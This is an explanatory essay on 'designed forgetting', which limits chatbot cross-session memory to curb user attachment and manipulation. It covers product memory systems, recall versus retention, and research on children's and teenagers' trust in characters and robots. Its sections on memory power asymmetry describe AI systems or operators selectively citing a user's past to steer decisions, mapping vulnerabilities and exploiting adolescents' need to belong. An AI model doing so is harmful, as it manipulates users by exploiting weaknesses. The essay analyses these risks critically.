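# Designed forgetting as a way to limit AI attachment and influence

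## What AI systems remember and how they could be made to forget

Designed forgetting means deliberately limiting what an AI system can recall about a person, or what its operator keeps on file, by default or by rule. The proposal concerns chatbots, including general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which are designed for ongoing friendship or romance. Many of these products now have cross-session memory, meaning they use information from earlier conversations in later ones.

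Companies present chatbot memory as a convenience, since a user who has mentioned being vegetarian should not have to mention it again. Some psychiatrists, researchers and designers worry that a lonely or young user may grow attached to a chatbot that remembers, rely on it and become easier to influence. A chatbot that asks how last week's exam went, for example, can come to feel like someone who cares about the answer. These critics propose that companies deliberately limit memory, above all for children and adolescents, and some psychiatrists want it off by default for minors.

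### How past conversations reach the model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, fixed during training, that a computer uses to predict text. Chatting with the model doesn't change those numbers. Each time a user sends a message, the software around the model combines the company's instructions with the conversation so far and passes the whole text to the model, which produces a reply. The model appears to remember earlier messages because it processes them again each time. The amount of text it can take in at once is called its context window. Without cross-session memory, a new conversation starts with nothing in that window about what the user said in earlier conversations.

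Developers make the model seem continuous by putting text about the user back into the window. One way is a memory profile, a short stored summary inserted at the start of each conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at Google DeepMind, used a simple version. Its 992 participants discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, software summarized all the sessions so far at the end of each day and inserted the new summary into the next day's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the conversation. The control group's chatbot started each session with no information from earlier ones.

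Commercial products do much the same with more complex systems. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 product announcement, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, which the system wrote during a conversation, usually only on a strong cue such as the word "remember". A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews many past chats and builds a picture of the user without being asked. The 2026 version also updates this picture over time, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help page, describes a system that saves separate topics during a conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the new date is available in the next chat. An older version rewrote a single summary every 24 hours.

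The other way is to search the user's earlier chats. Claude can do this on paid plans through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds stored passages relevant to the current question and copies them into the context window. A search can recover details that a short profile has no room for, but something in the current conversation has to trigger it. A profile loses detail but is there from the first message, so the profile is mainly what lets a chatbot raise an old subject unprompted.

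### Recall and retention

Recall is the information the model can use in conversation, while retention refers to what the company keeps on its servers. Profiles and transcripts are stored separately, so changing one does not necessarily change the other, and much of what products offer as forgetting affects only recall.

AI systems can stop using a memory without deleting the information behind it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, turning memory off does not delete past chats, and if the user turns it on again, the system may create new memories from the chats that remain. The option "Don't mention this again" makes future references less likely but does not delete the source. In Microsoft's programming tools, asking the AI agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud "downvotes" it, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*. To delete it permanently, the user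 has to go to a separate settings page.

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. Anthropic warns that the same is true of Claude, and users have to remove the leftover memories one by one. Someone who erases an embarrassing conversation may find that the chatbot still refers to it.

Deletion takes time and has exceptions. OpenAI says it schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was preserving deleted and temporary chats because of a 2025 court order. Users could no longer restore those chats in ChatGPT, but the text still existed. Google (2026) keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours but uses only the last 24 hours of conversation as context for replies. It keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three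 years, disconnected from the user's account.

Some information can carry over even when memory is off. OpenAI has developed what it calls safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. Turning memory off does not disable safety uses of this kind.

The worry about attachment concerns recall, because a transcript that never reaches the context window cannot make a chatbot seem to know anyone. Retention affects privacy, since a company, a court or a thief can still read the transcript. It also determines whether someone can restore recall by changing a setting.

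### Forms of designed forgetting

People forget unless they make an effort to remember. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025), a theoretical paper, treats mutual forgetting as a normal part of human relationships. It points out that AI systems instead keep information unless an engineer builds in a way to lose it.

The bluntest way to make an AI system forget is to give it no cross-session memory. ChatGPT and Gemini offer this for individual conversations as "temporary" chats, and Claude as "incognito" chats, though ChatGPT lets users decide at the outset whether existing memories may inform the replies. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that users have to choose these modes before they start, and often realise only after confiding something that they don't want it carried beyond that conversation. Removing cross-session memory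 also doesn't erase the history of a user who keeps returning to the same long conversation, because the old messages are still in the thread.

Expiry deletes information after a set time. To clear out stale information, GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, deletes any stored fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days, though successful use may restart that period. In a companion app, the same rule might never delete what the user came back to most often, such as a bereavement or a break-up. A fixed limit counted from the day of the disclosure would avoid that problem.

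Gradual compression makes a memory vaguer over time, so that a quarrel with a particular friend becomes "trouble with friends" and later drops out. A related technique, decay, leaves old memories unchanged but makes them less likely to surface. Aurinfer, a small vendor of software for AI characters, assigns each type of memory a decay rate, from 0.1 for short-term memories that last hours or days to 0.0001 for long-term ones that last years. If this decay is exponential, a memory's strength after time *t* is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate, and a rate ten times smaller makes the memory last ten times as long. OpenAI's dreaming already rewrites memories as they age, but it does this to keep them accurate. Getting it to make them less specific would require new instructions more than new technology.

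Selective forgetting keeps chosen categories of information out of an AI's memory. By default, Claude does not store sensitive matters such as health, ethnicity, religious belief or politics, though users can allow it to. It does not store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status even if the user asks. Companies' lists follow conventional ideas of sensitive data, but Xu and colleagues found that users want to exclude a wider range of information. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted them into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences. They then built FENCE, a filter that lets a user choose categories once and afterwards keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory, while the model can still use the information during that conversation. Fifteen people who tried it found it more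 usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards, which is encouraging about the interface but is not evidence about its effect on attachment.

A reset lets the user decide whether the system forgets. Claude's reset permanently deletes all memories, whereas pausing keeps them but stops Claude from using them. ChatGPT's "Delete and turn off memory" option clears the information in its memory summary but doesn't delete past chats. A company can also leave memory off by default for minors without changing how the memory system works.

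Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has quarrelled with her friend Maya, who will not sit with her at lunch. She also mentions a maths test on Friday. On Thursday she opens a new conversation and writes that she does not want to go to school. If the chatbot has full memory, it can reply, "Is it still Maya? You said on Monday that she wouldn't sit with you."

| Form of forgetting | What the model can say on Thursday |
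|---|---|
| No cross-session memory | "I'm sorry. What's making today hard?" |
| Expiry after two days | The same open question. With a 28-day limit, it can still name Maya. |
| Gradual compression | "Has it been a difficult week with friends?" |
| Exclusion of emotional disclosures | "Is it the maths test tomorrow?" |
| Reset by the user | The open question if she reset the memory after Monday's chat; otherwise it can name Maya. |
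| Off by default for minors | The open question, unless she or a parent has turned memory on. |

The result in the exclusion row depends heavily on how the company defines the excluded category. A rule modelled on Claude's default list would probably not exclude the quarrel, because the list covers health and beliefs, and Claude is meant to remember the people in a user's life. If FENCE were set to protect emotional disclosures, it would withhold Monday's whole conversation, including the maths test. A filter that removed only the quarrel would produce the reply in the table, in which the system guesses wrongly from the one remaining fact.

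The default for minors also leaves a gap. If the girl turned memory on that Thursday, a system built like ChatGPT's could form memories from Monday's chat, which is still in her history. Claude is stricter in a comparable case, and never adds conversations held while memory is paused. Under most of these forms, she could also reopen Monday's chat and continue it, which would put its full text back in the context window.

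### Attachment, dependence and manipulation

Attachment is a lasting emotional bond to a particular partner, shown by seeking that partner out and by distress at separation. A user is emotionally dependent on a system when they rely on it for comfort or decisions and find that reliance hard to reduce, or when the reliance displaces other support. Manipulation means influencing a person by exploiting their vulnerabilities rather than by giving reasons.

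Attachment, dependence and manipulation can each occur alone, though writers on companion apps often treat them as the same thing. The girl might be attached to her chatbot without depending on it, missing it on holiday but still ringing her friends and making up her own mind. Another teenager might be dependent without being attached, unable to settle any worry without asking a chatbot but willing to switch brands tomorrow without regret. Manipulation requires neither, since a stranger can exploit someone's vulnerability in a single conversation. Persuasion is not in itself manipulation either. If a chatbot persuades the girl to apologise to Maya by giving her good reasons, it has influenced her without exploiting a vulnerability.

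The distinction matters because measuring one of these outcomes does not measure the others. Akbulut and colleagues asked separately about closeness to the AI, overreliance on its suggestions and willingness to disclose. To test overreliance, they had participants collect alternative uses for a household object from an AI that sometimes proposed impossible ones, and counted how many of the impossible uses participants accepted. A person could accept many of these without feeling anything for the chatbot. Closeness is also milder than attachment, which involves distress when the partner is gone.

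The case for designed forgetting is that memory produces felt continuity, the user's sense of meeting the same partner again and being known by it, and that this continuity leads to attachment. In this argument, attachment then gives the AI influence, because people listen to those they are bonded to and fear losing them. That influence can make users dependent or be used to manipulate them.

If memory affects influence through a chain of steps, its total effect is the product of the effects at each step. Suppose that switching memory on raises felt continuity by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each of the two later steps passes on 0.3 of a standard deviation for every one it receives. Memory then raises influence by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.30, and a trial of that size would almost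 certainly miss one so small. If all three step sizes were 0.7, the total effect would be 0.34, and the same trial would probably detect it. The step sizes are invented, but they show why strong evidence for one step is not enough to show that memory increases influence.

Influence may also occur without some steps in the chain. The system, or whoever directs it, could use a stored note that the girl dreads being left out to influence her, whether or not she is attached to the system. Forgetting the note would protect her even if continuity had nothing to do with attachment. Attachment may also grow from things other than memory, such as a warm manner, simulated feelings or a reply at three in the morning. To the extent that it does, a chatbot that forgot her every night could still renew her attachment each day.

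## Why memory might create attachment and power

### When forgetting was the default

The argument for designed forgetting began with the internet, before chatbots had memories. In the book *Delete* (2009), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of information policy, wrote that forgetting had always been the norm for humans and remembering the exception, because keeping a record took money and effort. *When Folly Is Forever*, a review on the website of the American think tank EPPC, repeats the book's example of Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, for which paper alone made up two-thirds of the price. Digital storage is now so cheap that it is often easier to keep thousands of photographs than to sort through them and delete the bad ones. Records therefore survive even when nobody has decided to keep them.

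VPM's *Excerpt* (2009) reprints the book's opening, which describes two people harmed by old records. Stacy Snyder, a 25-year-old trainee teacher, had posted a photograph of herself in a pirate hat, drinking from a plastic cup, captioned "drunken pirate". Her university refused her a teaching certificate because of it, although she had passed all her exams. Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist in his late sixties, was crossing into the United States in 2006 when a border guard looked him up online and found a 2001 article in which Feldmar mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s. Officials held him for four hours and barred him from the country, though he had not taken drugs since 1974.

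Mayer-Schönberger took these cases to show that forgetting makes forgiveness possible, because people can then judge Feldmar as he is now rather than as he was forty years ago. Forgetting also helps people change, and he asked whether perfect records might make us as unforgiving to ourselves as to others. He expected people to censor themselves if they know the record is permanent.

In *Useful Void*, Mayer-Schönberger (2007) called for a simple rule that would make forgetting the default again, rather than comprehensive new laws. He later proposed expiration dates for information in *Delete*. According to Herbert Burkert's 2010 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he also considers privacy law, personal restraint and total transparency in the book, and presents expiry as one part of a mix of remedies.

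Snyder and Feldmar both suffered because a third party found a public record, whereas a chatbot's memory of a user is normally private. Their cases therefore support limits on retention more directly than limits on recall, and neither involves attachment. The point about self-censorship weakens the worry about attachment, since a user who fears the record will presumably confide less.

### Memory power asymmetry

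Dorri and Zwick move the argument from public records to relationships. They start from mutual forgetting. After a quarrel, for example, both people forget the details, so neither can hold the other to every word. Memory power asymmetry is their term for the structural imbalance of power that arises when one party to a relationship is far better able to record, retain, retrieve and integrate the shared history. That party can then use and interpret the history selectively in ways the other cannot. Both parties were present for the events, but only one can look them up, unlike in a used-car sale where the dealer knows about a fault that was always hidden from the buyer.

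The asymmetry has four dimensions, which the case of the girl who quarrelled with Maya illustrates. Persistence is how long and how stably memories last, which determines whether Monday's chat still exists next year. Accuracy is how closely memories match what happened, including whether the record has her words right. Accessibility is how easily the system can find a memory and bring it up at the right moment, such as when she mentions lunch. Integration is how far the system links memories from different times, topics and channels, which determines whether it connects the quarrel with what she searched for that night. Companies already advertise this kind of integration. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) lists search histories and social media feeds among the sources that chatbot memory may draw on.

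Strategic memory deployment is one of four mechanisms that Dorri and Zwick say turn better memory into power. It means bringing up selected parts of the past to influence a present decision. Their example is an assistant that reminds a user that they felt worse the last time they skipped the gym for three weeks. The reminder may well help. But the same assistant could leave out the month when the user skipped the gym and felt fine, and a company that sells gym memberships would have a reason to design it that way. Bringing up a memory can also win goodwill. Pintea and Ray, in *Deliberate Memory Display Can Enhance Conveyed Value*, found that deliberately showing people you remember them is an effective way to convey that you value them. They tested this in simulated job interviews with 404 people and an ice-breaker exercise with 156.

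Narrative control is the power to settle what happened. Dorri and Zwick imagine a customer who disputes a loan refusal. The provider cites archived conversations with its AI adviser, while the customer has only their own recollection. The archive may be accurate, but only the provider can search it for passages that help its case.

The mechanism called dependence asymmetry comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson's theory that A's power over B grows with B's need for something A controls, and shrinks as B finds alternatives. Here A controls the user's shared history with the assistant. Someone who has relied on one assistant for years to keep track of commitments and routines would lose all of that history by switching to a rival, and may accept a price rise to avoid switching. This lock-in can occur without emotional dependence. A right to take one's memories to a competitor would reduce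 it without any forgetting.

Vulnerability accumulation is the gradual mapping of someone's fears, temptations and money troubles. Dorri and Zwick cite the American retailer Target, which predicted from customers' shopping which of them were pregnant, though the customers had not told it. In 2007, Mayer-Schönberger had the same worry about impulsive comments, which others could combine into a "composite picture". Schneier quotes the passage in *Teaching Computers How to Forget*. The Target case suggests a limit to selective forgetting, because a filter that blocks health information may not stop a system from inferring someone's health from their shopping.

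An imbalance of memory is not always harmful. A family doctor also has records that the patient could never reconstruct, and few patients would want them destroyed. Professional duties limit what the doctor may do with the records, and the doctor usually gains nothing by exploiting them. Dorri and Zwick allow for this by making the harm depend partly on whose goals the memory serves. But this implies that a duty of loyalty might prevent some of the harm that they want forgetting to prevent.

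They propose that expiry, decay and easy resets would weaken the link between the asymmetry and its harms, without necessarily removing the benefits of memory. These harms include vulnerability, regret and a sense of being stuck with an old identity. They expect this to work better where short retention is the default and a reset carries no penalty. This is a hypothesis, because their paper contains no data. One test they suggest is to compare an assistant that keeps conversations for 30 days with one that keeps them for two years.

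Dorri and Zwick also propose that users' well-being rises with the AI's memory advantage up to a peak and then falls. On this view, a short retention window helps users, while years of records from every part of life harm them. If they are right, the value of forgetting depends on whether today's products are past the peak, and cutting memory in a product below it would leave its users worse off. Dorri and Zwick do not say where the peak is. They also expect it to vary with each user's trust in the company and concern for privacy, so almost any single result could be made to fit their proposition.

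### Forgetting by the model and records for the user

If only the model forgets, the company keeps much of this power, because it can still quote any logs it has kept in a dispute or search them for the user's weaknesses. The imbalance may grow, because the user can no longer ask the chatbot what they said earlier. Promises about forgetting can also mislead. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), a chatbot told about half of the participants that it would not remember the conversation. The researchers still logged every message for debugging and word counts, though they did not inspect the content.

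Giving users access to the records might limit the company's power more than making the model forget. If the company quotes from a user's history, a user who can search the full history and correct the profile can respond with other quotations. Dorri and Zwick recommend memory that users can see, understand and challenge, and they expect it to make people feel more fairly treated even where the asymmetry remains large.

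However, companies may not want to show users everything. Mikhail Parakhin, quoted in Willison (2025), says the team launching memory in Microsoft's Bing first meant to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles after people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". To reduce the asymmetry, a company has to show its inferences as well as the facts it has saved, but users are most likely to dispute the inferences.

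Editing an AI companion's memory also does little to reduce attachment. A user who corrects the details it has stored about them may feel better known than before.

### Disclosure and closeness

Researchers often explain attachment with social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973. In this theory, people grow close by telling each other more about themselves, in both breadth and depth. Akbulut and colleagues describe breadth as the variety of topics, the detail within each and the time spent on them, and depth as how personal the information is. Breadth usually increases first. At each step people weigh the rewards of opening up against the risks, and they go further if the last disclosure went well. The girl might begin with her maths test, move on to Maya, and only weeks later admit that she dreads being left out. *Beyond Small Talk*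 (2026) cites earlier research showing that disclosure and liking reinforce each other.

Attachment should form faster when an AI system remembers, since the user can pick up where they left off. Suppose a user reveals one unit of personal information each session, and the system carries a share *r* of its stored information into the next. After *n* sessions it holds 1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹ units. With perfect memory, *r* is 1 and the total grows by one unit per session without limit. If half carries over, the total never reaches two, and if nine-tenths carries over, it never reaches ten. The model is a simplification, but it shows why even partial forgetting would cap the history the system can draw on.

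People may also take being remembered as a sign that they matter to someone. Ray, Gomillion and colleagues argue in *On Being Forgotten* that people make this inference because they know they remember what matters to them. In their study, 56 students kept a diary for two weeks and reported 461 occasions on which someone forgot them or something about them. On average, the students felt slightly less important to that person and slightly less close afterwards (3.73 and 3.76 on a scale where 4 meant no change).

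Ray and colleagues then ran an experiment, with 44 participants in the analysis. Each participant exchanged increasingly personal answers with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers, and later saw notes suggesting that the partner either remembered the conversation well or had forgotten most of it. Participants whose partner seemed to have forgotten felt less important and liked the partner less, while the others showed no significant change on either measure.

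That last result is a problem for the theory as applied to chatbots, because it suggests that people take memory for granted and react when it fails. If so, remembering would do more to prevent a loss of closeness than to create closeness. But the participants had only just had the conversation, and a chatbot that brings up a remark from last spring might make a stronger impression. Strictly speaking, the signal is also false when it comes from a chatbot, because software can save a detail about anyone with almost no effort, though a user who knows this may still feel flattered.

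Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, looked for the process in conversations with an AI. Twenty-four students talked to a voice agent with memory for about five minutes a day over ten sessions and rated each session on seven-point scales. When a student's rating of feeling remembered was one point higher, their comfort with disclosure in the next session was 0.165 points higher, after allowing for their comfort in the current one. That fits the theory, but the influence also seemed to run the other way, as students who had enjoyed a session more felt better remembered in the next one, by 0.343 points for each point of enjoyment. One of the two questions about memory also asked whether the agent "understands me", which students could rate highly for reasons other than memory. Every student used the agent with memory, so the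 study cannot show what would have happened without that memory.

One student in Sumida and colleagues' study said the agent forgot their cat's name and asked the same questions again. After that, the student treated the sessions as speaking practice and gave up trying to build a relationship. An advocate of designed forgetting could call this a success, though the student had expected the agent to remember and might have reacted differently to one that had never claimed to.

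Forgetting can also make people more willing to confide. In what psychologists call the "stranger on the train" effect, people tell a fellow passenger things they would keep from a friend, because they will never see the passenger again and there will be no consequences. Similarly, when Cox and colleagues' chatbot asked about loneliness in the first session, people were more comfortable answering a "stranger" that said it would forget than a "companion" that said it would remember. Unlike the passenger, a chatbot that forgets is available again the next night, so a lonely user could confide in the same stranger for months.

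People also form bonds with characters that remember nothing about them. A viewer may grieve when a soap opera kills off a favourite character. Psychologists call such one-sided bonds parasocial, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) applies the idea to AI companions. Such a bond can rest entirely on the viewer's own memory and on a character who is recognisably the same each week. A chatbot that forgets its users but keeps its name, voice and manner is constant in the same way, which may be why closeness grew in Akbulut and colleagues' trial whether or not the chatbot had memory. A chatbot's manner can also encourage disclosure by itself. In a three-week study described in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), people disclosed more deeply to a chatbot that told them things about itself.

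So memory is not necessary for attachment. It could still strengthen it, since a soap character cannot ask how the exam went.

### Records that hold people to an old self

In *To grow, we must forget… but now AI remembers everything*, Amy Chivavibul fears that an AI assistant with a long memory will gradually narrow its users' lives. She compares it to Mary, a friend with a perfect memory. At first Mary is delightful company, because she knows your favourite dishes and books the right restaurant. Then you suggest trying a new sushi place, and she reminds you that last year you said sushi wasn't your thing. Mary never forbids anything, but she keeps citing your past preferences as proof of who you are. The danger should be greatest in adolescence if identity is still forming then.

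This is Mayer-Schönberger's point about change, but here no hostile university or border guard is involved. It also fits research that Dorri and Zwick cite, which suggests that people keep revising their memories to suit their current goals and sense of themselves. A written profile does not change in this way unless someone designs it to.

The brevity of a memory profile may make the problem worse, though Chivavibul writes as if the assistant recalls everything. Shortening "said last March, after a bad meal, that sushi wasn't for them" to "dislikes sushi" makes a remark that is easy to set aside sound like a permanent trait. Gradual compression could therefore backfire. If a chatbot reduces the quarrel with Maya to "trouble with friends", the vaguer version reveals less, but it describes the girl more than it describes a bad week at school.

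A dated record can even help someone see that they have changed. In Dorri and Zwick's example, an assistant points out that a customer disliked a product at first and later reordered it twice. Chivavibul's suggestions include showing when the system last used a memory, asking the user whether to keep, revise or forget it, and letting it expire unless the user renews it. Most of these keep the memory and make it easier to revise. They would address her worry about Mary, but people might well grow attached more easily to an assistant that is always up to date.

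### Whether adults may choose to be remembered

Many adults want a chatbot to remember them, for good reasons. If being forgotten makes people feel unimportant, as Ray and colleagues found, then a companion designed to forget could hurt its user a little every day. A widower who talks to one in the evenings would have to keep explaining that his wife has died. Forcing this on him for his own good is paternalistic, and the evidence that it would help him is so far mostly theoretical.

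A user's wish to be remembered may itself be a product of attachment, much as a smoker's wish for a cigarette is a product of smoking. This comparison has some merit when the user has tried to cut down on using the AI and failed. But the wish alone doesn't show that the attachment is unhealthy, because close relationships normally make people want more time together, and we don't treat a husband's desire for his wife's company as a symptom.

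The objection is much weaker against a default than against a ban. Mayer-Schönberger wanted to restore forgetting as the default while letting people choose to keep things, and a widower who can turn memory on in a minute loses very little. The system can also keep a memory without bringing it up unprompted. *Before Bringing It Up*, which draws on interviews about AI companions, distinguishes holding information from having permission to use it in a particular way, and recommends that companions avoid any subject the user has closed. The widower's companion could store the fact that his wife died and wait for him to mention her.

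The autonomy objection is also weaker for a 14-year-old. Parents and lawmakers already make many choices for children that they could not properly make for adults, so the dispute is mainly about whether memory harms children enough to justify restricting it.

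## What developmental psychology predicts

Children may respond differently from adults when an AI remembers them. Young children are still learning whom to trust and which things have feelings. Teenagers know more about machines, but they care intensely about being accepted by their peers and are still working out who they are. Developmental psychology therefore makes separate predictions for young children and teenagers, though most of its evidence comes from studies involving parents, teachers, toys and robots.

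### Attachment in early childhood

John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, developed attachment theory in the mid-twentieth century. He argued that infants evolved to stay close to a protective adult, and that a warm, continuous relationship with that adult supports mental health throughout life. His collaborator Mary Ainsworth, a developmental psychologist, devised the Strange Situation to assess this bond. In it, a mother briefly leaves her infant in an unfamiliar room and then returns. Securely attached infants use their mother as a base for exploring and go to her for comfort. Insecure-avoidant infants tend to keep away from her, while insecure-resistant infants are so preoccupied with her that they explore little. Later researchers added a disorganised group, whose behaviour follows no consistent strategy.

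In this theory, the bond depends on a caregiver who is available when the infant needs comfort and who notices the infant's signals, reads them correctly and answers promptly. The caregiver must also be a particular person, so an equally kind stranger cannot take their place.

Cross-session memory can make a chatbot more responsive but not more available, since a chatbot that forgets everything can still be reached at three in the morning. A model can respond to what a child has just typed without any stored history. But a mother who knows that her son goes quiet when he is ashamed will understand his silence better than a stranger would, and a memory profile could hold that kind of knowledge.

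Memory matters most to the third feature, which requires the child to recognise the caregiver and the caregiver to know the child. A constant name and voice may be enough for the child to recognise the caregiver, but the caregiver needs memory to know the child. Being known probably matters more once children can talk about the past, because a baby cannot ask what its mother remembers. Bowlby and Ainsworth were describing adults who feed, hold and protect an infant, which a chatbot cannot do, so their theory applies to chatbots only by analogy.

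### Trust in familiar teachers and mothers

Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, tested whether familiarity gives an adult influence over what small children believe. Sixty-one children aged three, four and five watched films of two teachers, one from their own preschool or kindergarten class and one they did not know. The teachers gave conflicting names or uses for odd objects such as a toilet flapper, and the children chose whom to ask and whose answer to accept. Three-year-olds chose the familiar teacher 68% of the time, four-year-olds 64% and five-year-olds 78%, compared with the 50% expected if familiarity made no difference. Each teacher was familiar to some of the children and a stranger to others, so the teachers' looks or manner could not explain the preference.

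The children then watched the two teachers name four everyday objects. For half the children, the familiar teacher got every name wrong, calling a brush a plate, for example, while the stranger got them all right. Although every child knew the correct names, the three-year-olds still chose their own teacher for new objects about 60% of the time, not significantly less than before. The four-year-olds now chose her about half the time, and the five-year-olds less than one time in five.

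At the end, the researchers asked the children how well each teacher had answered. The three-year-olds who had watched their own teacher answer wrongly were right only 27% of the time, and seem to have misremembered her mistakes in her favour. Only about ten children of each age saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between three-year-olds and five-year-olds is large.

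On this evidence, a familiar partner has the most unearned influence over the youngest children, and by age five a child will stop relying on one that is plainly wrong. But any of the children could spot these mistakes. A child who asks a talking toy whether a classmate dislikes them has no similar way to tell if the answer is wrong.

The experiment also varied how well the child knew the teacher, not how well the teacher knew the child. If the child's familiarity with the teacher produces the trust, a chatbot that forgets its users but has the same name and voice would keep most of their trust.

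But familiarity alone is probably not enough. *Young children's trust in their mother's claims* (Corriveau, Harris and colleagues) followed 147 children whose attachment to their mothers was assessed in the Strange Situation at 15 months. At about five, the children saw pictures of hybrid animals, which their mother and a stranger named differently. The 96 securely attached children tended to accept their mother's answer when an animal was half cow and half horse, but tended to side with the stranger when it was three-quarters bird and their mother called it a fish.

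The 26 avoidant children had also known their mothers all their lives, yet they showed no preference for their mothers' answers even when the object gave no clue. The nine resistant children relied on their mothers most, and did not consistently reject their mothers' answers even when the picture contradicted them. That result is fragile because the group was so small.

These findings support the claim that attachment gives a partner influence, but the influence had limits. Securely attached children tended to believe their mother when they had no other evidence, but they relied on their own eyes when they could judge for themselves. A child with a similar bond to a chatbot might reject its obvious errors and still accept its account of a friend's motives, which is harder to check. The researchers could not assign children to kinds of attachment, so another trait, such as self-confidence,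 may explain part of the pattern.

### Characters that know the child

Being known can also help a small child learn. Georgetown University's *Recently Completed STEM Studies*, a web page from the psychologist Sandra Calvert's laboratory, describes an experiment with 48 toddlers. From the age of 18 months, two groups spent three months with an unfamiliar interactive toy character, which the researchers had personalised for one group only. The personalised toy said the child's name, according to the Center for Scholars & Storytellers' *You've got a friend in me*. At 21 months, the toddlers watched the character demonstrate seriation (putting things in order by a feature such as size) on a screen, then tried it themselves.

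Toddlers with the personalised character did significantly better than a control group that had not seen the video, while those with the ordinary character did not. The personalised group also became more nurturing towards the toy over the months, and this behaviour was associated with better scores. The experiment was small, and finding that only the personalised group did significantly better than the control group is weaker evidence than a clear difference between the two character groups would be.

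The toy's stored facts about its owner resembled a small memory profile. Selective forgetting would probably keep such facts, because a rule against storing emotional disclosures does not cover a first name. If a name is enough to make a toddler more attached, the rule would not prevent some of the attachment it is meant to limit.

Personalisation was not essential, though. In a related Georgetown experiment, toddlers spent three months watching videos of a character and playing with it. They later did better than a control group at seriation (ordering objects by size), while toddlers who met the character only in the demonstration video did not.

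Older children learn from characters that know nothing about them. In *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters*, Calvert, Putnam and colleagues had 217 children, nearly all aged four to six, play a maths game with the television character Dora the Explorer while a hidden researcher controlled her replies. Children who saw Dora as a trustworthy friend solved sums such as 2 + 1 more quickly. Most of them presumably formed that parasocial bond by watching television, where Dora cannot remember anyone.

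Children also did better on a later task with physical objects if Dora's replies had depended on what they said. During the game itself, they answered just as fast when a responsive voice replaced the character, according to the Digital Wellness Lab's literature review *Children & Artificial Intelligence*. A model can respond this way using only the current conversation.

Teachers and programme-makers deliberately use the kind of bond that critics want to weaken. A tutor that greets a five-year-old by name may teach better as a result, and anyone arguing for forgetting has to weigh that benefit against the risk of attachment.

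### Feelings attributed to a robot

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues examined what older children believe about a robot they have just met. Ninety children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that a hidden person controlled. Robovie greeted each child by name, talked about coral, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. A researcher then stopped the game and put the robot in a closet while it protested that this was unfair and said it was scared of being alone in the dark. Afterwards, each child answered questions for about 50 minutes.

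| Children who thought that … | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie had feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie could be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| they might spend time with it if lonely | 80% | 97% | 77% |
| they could trust it with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| putting it in the closet was wrong | 57% | 70% | 37% |

Only 14% of the children thought Robovie was a living thing, but 81% rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was controlling it. The robot also complimented each child's shoes but wrongly called them orange, and 58% of the children did not correct it. Some said they had wanted to be polite, and one said they did not want to embarrass a robot they had just met.

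Robovie had no shared past with any of these children, so memory cannot explain their responses. A friendly manner, some personal history and a display of fear were enough to produce those responses within 15 minutes, and a chatbot that forgets could repeat all three every day.

However, children can credit a robot with feelings without being attached to it. The researchers did not test whether the children missed Robovie a week later, and the robot had just said it was scared, which drew attention to its feelings. Memory might still determine whether a strong first impression becomes a lasting bond.

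Children hold similar beliefs about ordinary products. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, describes a study of 6- to 10-year-olds and voice assistants in which 65% thought the assistant could be a friend and 41% would trust it with a secret. In the same study, 83% also thought it was fine to sell the assistant, according to the Digital Wellness Lab, so these children considered it less than a human friend.

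The younger children in that study were more likely to want the assistant's company when lonely. The Digital Wellness Lab suggests that a shift may come around age seven, as children get better at telling fantasy from reality, but it reports no clear cut-off. The Robovie results cast doubt on an early cut-off, since the 12-year-olds did not differ significantly from the 9-year-olds on any of the study's three overall scales. More than half of the 15-year-olds also said the robot could be a friend.

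### Teenagers and their peers

The case for protecting teenagers rests on what they need from other people, since they understand machines better than small children do. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg, participants played a driving game either alone or with two people their own age present. The presence of peers increased risk-taking more among 13- to 16-year-olds than among adults aged 24 and over.

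Radesky and colleagues argued in a May 2026 article in *JAMA Pediatrics* that chatbots exploit this sensitivity when they produce lines such as "I understand you", which prey on a teenager's drive to attach to peers and to belong. Memory could make such a line more convincing. If the chatbot followed it with details of a quarrel the teenager had described on Monday, those details might seem to show that it did understand.

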